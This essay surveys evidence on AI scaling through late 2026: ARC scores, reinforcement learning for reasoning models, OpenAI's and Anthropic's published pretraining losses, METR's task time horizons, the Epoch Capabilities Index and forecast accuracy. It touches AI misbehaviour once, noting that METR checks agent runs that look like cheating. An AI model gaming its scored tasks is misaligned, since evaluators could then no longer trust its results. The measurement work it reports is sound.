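The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released a harder version in March 2025. The average person solved about 60% of its puzzles, while leading AI systems solved less than 5%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. A third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People could solve every game, but leading models scored below 1% at launch. Low launch scores are weak evidence of a lasting barrier, because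 scores on both earlier versions also began near zero. They do show that new kinds of problems have kept appearing that people can solve right away but the best models at the time cannot.

Of the four predictions, Chollet's came closest to the truth. Making pretrained models much larger barely raised the ARC score. Reinforcement learning and more inference compute did raise it, when applied to models that pretraining had already made capable. This is evidence against the claim that bigger versions of GPT-3 would be enough by themselves, but not evidence that neural networks should be replaced or that less computation is needed.

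In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence. The respondents know the methods well, so their doubt is a reason not to treat the strong hypothesis as established. But the question didn't specify what counts as a current approach, so a respondent who had in mind a larger GPT-4 could have answered "unlikely" and still have expected reasoning models to go much further.

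## OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2: a test of the scaling trend

By the time the AAAI published its survey, many people thought that scaling had begun to fail. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and OpenAI had not followed it with a clearly larger model. In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A few days later Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

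In 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was back in an age of discovery. His reason, which he gave in a talk that December, was that computers keep getting more powerful but the supply of text for pretraining hardly grows, because there is only one internet. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) described growing evidence that the "pretraining paradigm" might be hitting a wall, just as governments were writing laws that assumed it would continue.

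OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders, said that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times more pretraining compute. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, had solved about 10%. But o3-mini, a far cheaper model, solved 87%. GPT-4.5 cost developers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to them that July.

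In November 2025 Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025. He still thought large computers would be useful, but he doubted that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform what AI could do.

### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI already had another way to improve its models. In September 2024 it had released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do this.

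OpenAI did not publish its method, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Leaving out some refinements, training then moves the parameters in the direction

average over the attempts of (r − r̄) × ∇ ln p(attempt),

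where r̄ is the average reward for the group and p(attempt) is the probability the model gave to everything it wrote in that attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, r̄ is 0.25. Each right attempt then has a weight of +0.75, which makes its steps more likely in future, and each wrong one has a weight of −0.25, which makes its steps less likely.

The model tries various habits, such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake, and the ones that lead to right answers become more common, so nobody has to write down the correct reasoning. When DeepSeek applied the method directly to a base model, the model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of thought grew much longer.

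The formula also shows why pretraining still matters. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes, and a better base model has more of these. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply it.

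After a reasoning model is trained, users can use more compute on an answer by letting the model think for longer or try several times. On AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Repeated attempts help even more if a program can check them. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. Without a checker, someone would have to pick out the correct answer.

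OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It said that o3 used about ten times more compute than o1 in both reinforcement learning and reasoning, and that scores were still rising. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) announced a single system that decides when to reply immediately and when to think for longer.

These models sped up progress on most tests. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The faster growth began five months before o1 came out, so the timing matches only roughly. Epoch AI also looked for a speed-up in four measures and found it in three. The fourth used unusual programming tasks on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions,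 so the gains may have been largest where the training was most intense.

### What the gains cost

OpenAI published two charts with o1, plotting its AIME score against reinforcement learning compute in one and inference compute in the other. In both, the score rose steadily as compute increased on a logarithmic scale, which many people took as good news. In 2025, Toby Ord read the charts as he had read the scaling laws for loss, and estimated that raising the score from about 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more inference compute or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

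Each tenfold increase in inference compute therefore adds about 30 points, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds about 15. A company pays for training once but for inference with every answer. If an answer costs one cent, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises that to a dollar, which is cheap for a mathematical proof but expensive for a search query.

Companies could easily increase reinforcement learning tenfold at first because they were using so little of it. Suppose it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining. Multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. Multiplying it by ten again makes it equal to pretraining and raises the total by another 82%. A third tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, indicated that Grok 4 was already using roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for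 pretraining in July 2025.

Ord also explains why reinforcement learning takes so much compute. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

Ord's figures come from one test and one early model, and OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axes. Scores that can't exceed 100% are also a poor measure of progress, because they have to flatten near the top. And the cost of a given level of performance has been falling fast. If it falls by 90% a year, an answer that takes 100 times more compute will cost the original amount after two years. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of the recent gains don't depend on unsustainable spending. Ord's reading still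 gives a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning could, without other improvements, keep producing gains as quickly as it did between o1 and o3.

### The loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, figures that companies usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers use loss as a shared measure of progress, and argued that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

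According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Since loss is the average of −ln p, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token is e^(−loss):

- GPT-3.5: e^(−0.99) ≈ 37%
- GPT-4: e^(−0.91) ≈ 40%
- the model at 0.76: e^(−0.76) ≈ 47%

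"Typical" here means the geometric mean. The ordinary average is higher, because many tokens in a program are almost certain.

The improvement from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so its effect compounds over a passage. Over 100 tokens, the losses add up to 91 for GPT-4 and 76 for the newer model, so the newer model gives the passage e¹⁵, or about three million, times the probability that GPT-4 gave it. A model with a lower loss could also compress a file further. A million tokens would take up about 164 kilobytes with GPT-4's predictions and about 137 with the newer model's. Weights & Biases, an AI software company, reported that the team behind GPT-4.5 also thought of pretraining as compression and trusted loss more than test scores.

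OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Because the code is private, copies of it are unlikely to have entered the training data from the web, a common problem with public tests. But the sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and contains only code. Reasoning does not affect the result, because the base model predicts each token without first generating any reasoning.

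METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra also wrote the biological anchors forecast.

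The number seven is uncertain, partly because only a handful of models came out after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The slow line also averages over two very different periods. The loss dropped by 0.08 in the four months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved for almost three years. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out at the end of 2025, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and reasoning.

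The people who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were therefore right about the base models OpenAI was selling. How strongly this counts as evidence against AI becoming very powerful depends on why the loss stopped falling. OpenAI seems to have used its improvements to make models cheaper instead of better at prediction, since GPT-4o had about the same loss as GPT-4 but at launch cost developers a sixth as much per input token.

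GPT-4.5, the one model that OpenAI did make much larger, had a lower loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, puts it at 0.876, about 4% below GPT-4's. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute has a loss about 2.7% lower than Chinchilla's. These percentages are for different texts, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-4.5 seems to have predicted text about as well as the scaling laws would suggest. Customers found this less valuable than reasoning.

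Raschka takes the figures as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau. They rule out the strongest claim made in 2024, that better base models were no longer possible. But OpenAI's graph plots the models by date, and Raschka would have preferred compute. Without compute figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new models lie on the old scaling curve or a better one.

### Why the fall became faster

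The change may be partly a measurement error. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. The figures give the loss per token, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. If a new scheme splits the same passage into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well has a loss of 1.00 per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o and later models may have been better than their losses suggest, and the flat years may have been less flat than they appear.

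That change came in 2024, so it can't explain a drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. A bias towards code is another possible cause. If OpenAI trained on more code, or on code more like its own, the loss on this sample would fall faster than the loss on legal documents or novels.

Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, because they come from another company and another body of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published them on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws at OpenAI, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. As 机器之心 reports them, the losses were:

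| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These numbers are not comparable with OpenAI's, but how fast they fell is informative. The loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and about twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. The change is smaller without the unreleased model, because Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, is at 0.237. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a speed-up at Anthropic, though a less clear one than at OpenAI, and thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years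 when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Something probably did improve at both companies in 2026, but the sevenfold acceleration seems specific to OpenAI.

Large new data centres were coming into use, so more compute could explain the improvement, but OpenAI has not published the training compute of these models. At Anthropic, more compute can't be the main cause. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and another of the 2020 scaling-law researchers, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵, so models far better than GPT-4 used less than five times as much compute. Kaplan attributes most of the gain to better algorithms. He also says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, writing training text and reinforcement learning.

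Another explanation is that several years of research reached OpenAI's products at about the same time. While the company focused on reasoning, it could keep building on much the same base model. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, 0.904, and o3 is at 0.902. Improvements in data and design could accumulate without appearing in any released model, and the next generation of base models could then use all of them at once. Pachocki also seems to see the gains of 2026 as a burst, since he writes that a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

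The most consequential explanation would be that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. Coding agents became much more useful in late 2025, just before the break. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts that the blogger began in 2024, gives a reason for caution about this explanation. In late 2026, nostalgebraist noted that Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, which many people credited to coding agents. OpenAI's scores had sped up in the same way in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much. Each company's scores sped up once, and nostalgebraist thinks both speedups may simply be gains from reasoning training, which Anthropic began later.

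This argument applies to test scores but can't explain a fall in the loss. The companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, so any fall has to come from pretraining. The argument does show how easily a jump that happens to coincide with better coding agents can be mistaken for their effect.

If the fall comes from a backlog of research, it should slow down once OpenAI has put the waiting improvements into its models. If it comes from AI systems doing more and more of the research, it should continue or get faster, and other companies with similar tools should see it too. Ten months of data isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. For now, the backlog seems the most likely main cause at OpenAI, because it also explains the flat years and the weaker change at Anthropic. Extra compute probably contributed.

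### What loss leaves out

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, the paper that found thresholds in exam scores, also compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same data. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. Pretraining loss is therefore a good predictor of ability among base models of one family. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

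The relation breaks down once companies add different amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |

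GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting code, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss doesn't measure much of what makes models capable.

The number of index points gained for a given fall in loss also varies. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have come with a gain of about 50 points, but the gain was 27, even though OpenAI had more than a year to improve its reinforcement learning as well. The exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight, since they depend on how the index's makers built the scale, but a much faster fall in loss did not produce a much faster rise in ability.

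Base-model loss probably reflects some part of a model's intelligence, so a sharp break in the loss should have produced a break in tests of ability. Yet neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index showed one in early 2026. On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, published a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing at length before they answer. Loss measures how well a model predicts a single token, but the tests don't limit how many tokens a model can write, so scores reflect both skills.

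On this account, OpenAI's progress from 2024 to 2025 came mostly from better use of many tokens, and its progress in 2026 has come more from better prediction of each token. Total progress could then stay fairly smooth while its source changed. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR says that such notes get less review than its reports. One could test it by limiting all the models to short answers. If the hypothesis is right, their scores should then follow the loss much more closely, with little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and a clear jump in 2026.

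Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, improve while the loss stays the same. It compares reasoning models that were released at different times but built on base models with the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web pages or other text, which is mildly reassuring because OpenAI used only code.

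Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies. If it does, roughly half of recent progress would have continued even if base models had stopped improving. Companies that could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into other ways of improving their systems, which would speed up that half of progress. But those other methods might also run into the diminishing returns that Ord describes, with no better base models to offset them. OpenAI's history from 2023 to 2025 suggests that a company can make its models much more capable while their loss barely changes.

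Loss would also become less informative if governments or companies set limits on it. Kaplan gives several ways to make a base model's loss worse without weakening the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of a run or training on a goal besides predicting the next token. Customers never see the loss, so a worse figure wouldn't put them off.

### Which abilities appear at which loss

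When OpenAI published its graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. As far as anyone has shown, he is right. A forecaster in 2023 could have extended the curve to a loss of 0.76, but could not have known that groundbreaking mathematics would begin there instead of at 0.85 or 0.60.

Important abilities have also appeared while the loss hardly changed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, described GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as an inflection point in coding. Willison thought the models had improved gradually but had crossed a threshold and could now solve many harder problems. The loss of OpenAI's models was still close to GPT-4's at that point.

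The mathematical results of 2026 show that the improvements so far have included very valuable abilities. But we can't infer from them whether the ability to run a company or a clinical trial comes at 0.70, at 0.50, or only with some other kind of training.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, at which the typical probability of the right token is about 50%. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November 2026. At the pace of 2026, the next models would enter that range within about three months and pass through it in another month or two. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, they would take about a year and a half to enter it. Unlike earlier versions of the scaling hypothesis, Pachocki's forecast specifies a level of loss in advance, but it is still hard to refute because it doesn't name the abilities.

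## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

A model's loss doesn't show which jobs it can do. METR tests this more directly by giving AI systems tasks that skilled people have already been timed on, and measuring how the systems' success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure with four steps:

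1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task is two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2.
2. METR gives a model the tools it needs and runs it six times on every task. A program scores the results, and people check any run that looks like cheating.
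3. A statistical program fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the time horizon and β a measure of how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is five hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks.

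A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on each task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help only with the mixed third.

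The people METR hires also start without any knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might finish a two-hour task in much less time.

### The trend since 2019

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR published the first results in March 2025. They used 170 tasks, including short software questions, longer programming and cybersecurity tasks, and a few open-ended problems in machine learning research. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since then.

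A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so one that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the number of tasks to 228 and gave new estimates for 14 models. The table shows some of these estimates and a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Ajeya Cotra wrote after joining METR.

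| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

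*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The updated doubling time is about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Over three years, that rate multiplies the horizon by 1,000, while 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies it by only 36.

The faster rate began before late 2026. For models released since 2024, METR had already found a doubling time of 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on the enlarged set. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tasks. On the enlarged set, the measured time horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line between them steeper.

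### Why the newest horizons are so uncertain

The top of the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is 12 times the bottom, while for o3 it is less than three times. METR can estimate a model's time horizon well when the model solves some of the long tasks and fails many others. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours at least once. Because it clearly failed so few, a handful of tasks determine where its success curve crosses 50%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

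The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and METR estimated the other 26. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, tests how such errors affect the results. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task took twice as long as METR thinks, for example, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same.

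An error that grew with the length of the task would change the measured growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster than an ordinary expert. METR would then have underestimated the newest models' horizons, and the true growth would be even faster.

The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A tenfold increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

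This means that some of the growth between GPT-4 and early 2025 was on an easier part of the scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of an hour, was already past that part, and Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours nine months later. By these central estimates, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months on the harder part of the scale.

### Tasks that need judgement

All the original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and most jobs are not like that. METR acknowledges this limitation. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Reinforcement learning makes the trend even harder to interpret, because companies can most easily train models on the same kind of task that METR can most easily score.

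The November update therefore included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage of it. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in its tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

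According to press coverage of the results on test design, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. But METR graded recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", an improvement on models a year earlier, which had been "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being one that a researcher would want to use. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

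METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic.

### Horizons inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how their models do on work that their own employees assign. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with METR's trend. In Naam's comparison, a projection of that trend gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon for Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models on METR's measure and the companies' own, the gap shrinks to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

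Several things could make the gap look larger than it is. Naam converts scores on another index into horizons, because METR had not measured these models directly. He also lists the objection that some of the tasks employees hand over may be impossible. If 15% of them are, a model has to solve 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. An employee who knows the code may also need only 20 minutes for something that would take METR's freelancers two hours. If the companies' figures use the employee's time, that alone would account for a factor of six.

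Even a 33-fold gap would only cause a delay if it stayed constant. Making up for it would take about five doublings, or a year and a half at the November rate and three years at the original one. METR has some evidence for this view, since it found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, though at very different levels.

Naam disagrees and argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than projected from June to October 2026. Five months at one company is a short record, but the gap is the right thing to watch. If horizons on assigned work keep falling further behind, the METR trend mostly shows that AI is getting better at tidy tasks, which supports only the weakest form of the claim that AI will become very powerful.

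### Putting many tests on one scale

METR's tasks are one of hundreds of collections used to test AI systems. Most tests are useful for only a short time, because they can't distinguish between weak models that all score 0% or between strong models that all score 100%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines such tests using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

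The method gives every model an ability C and every test a difficulty D, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose model 1 scores 50% on an old test and model 2 scores 88%. On a new test, model 2 scores 12% and model 3 scores 50%. If a is 1 for both tests, model 2 is two units of ability above model 1, and model 3 is two units above model 2. Model 3 is therefore four units above model 1, although the two never took the same test. Epoch AI later rescales the units to give more convenient numbers.

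The index ranks models well and can track progress for longer than any single test. But the size of a unit depends on the formula and the tests. Going from 130 to 140 may not be as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160, so a bend in the graph may come from the scale rather than a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures on which it found faster progress since 2024 focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

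People who expect AI to accelerate its own development look for a line that keeps getting steeper. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI and Anthropic each gained once from reasoning training, each company's line should instead get steeper once and then stay straight.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress before or after. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He concedes that the released models alone could fit that pattern. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

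A speed-up of 1.9 times would still fit one lasting change of pace, so it doesn't refute nostalgebraist. Unreleased models also appear on the graph months before they would have appeared as products. If the older points are all released models, including unreleased ones makes recent progress look faster than it was. METR had access to better evidence on this question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of it.

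### How well people have forecast these measures

At the turn of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year, in a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
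| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

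The forecasts of test scores were good, although some were easier because OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Some participants knew this when they answered. The forecasters did worse on outcomes other than test scores. They expected about half the revenue that the companies reached, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological and chemical risk from its models to "high", which it did.

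Most participants found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later were about as accurate in forecasting the 2025 results. So an accurate one-year forecast of test scores is little evidence for either view of the long run. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think they have little to do with most jobs.

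Some forecasts of time horizons have been too high. Earlier arguments had made very fast progress seem plausible in 2025. In August of that year, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that such progress could have meant a horizon of eight hours by then. METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 had been about 50% faster than the long-run rate, with no large jump.

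Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters, made the opposite mistake a few months later. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster than the trend. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be above about 40 hours. By 5 March, after the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too low.

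The 12-hour horizon was still below 24 hours, but ten months of the year remained. If the horizon doubled only every seven months from February, it would reach about 32 hours by December, and if it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 82. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours. Nobody could confirm such a figure with the tasks METR had at the time, and Cotra doubted that her colleagues could make enough new tasks of a similar kind.

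### Extending the line

METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. An S-shaped curve, which levels off at a maximum, is harder to rule out because its early part looks just like an exponential. The data can't show where the maximum would be until growth begins to slow.

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, which is 167 times Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, or a little over seven doublings. AI systems would reach a year-long horizon in the spring of 2028 at the November rate, and in the middle of 2030 at the original rate. Starting from 5.3 hours instead of 12 would delay the 2028 date by about four months, and starting from 66 hours would bring it forward by about nine. The larger uncertainties are whether the growth will continue and whether this scale is meaningful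 for year-long tasks.

METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share them. Cotra thinks long software projects are partly like this. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but a month-long project can be divided fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always has to be. AI agents had already written a C compiler, a precisely specified job that would take a person weeks or months, when their measured time horizon was still in hours. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to complete it.

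If every long project were just a bundle of shorter ones, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work could complete a project of any size, with some of them managing the others. Cotra expects this to work for a surprising amount of software, but probably not for everything. People on a project rely on an unwritten understanding of the whole, and dividing six months of work into pieces that don't require it might take two months.

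## Mathematics, software and the economy in 2026

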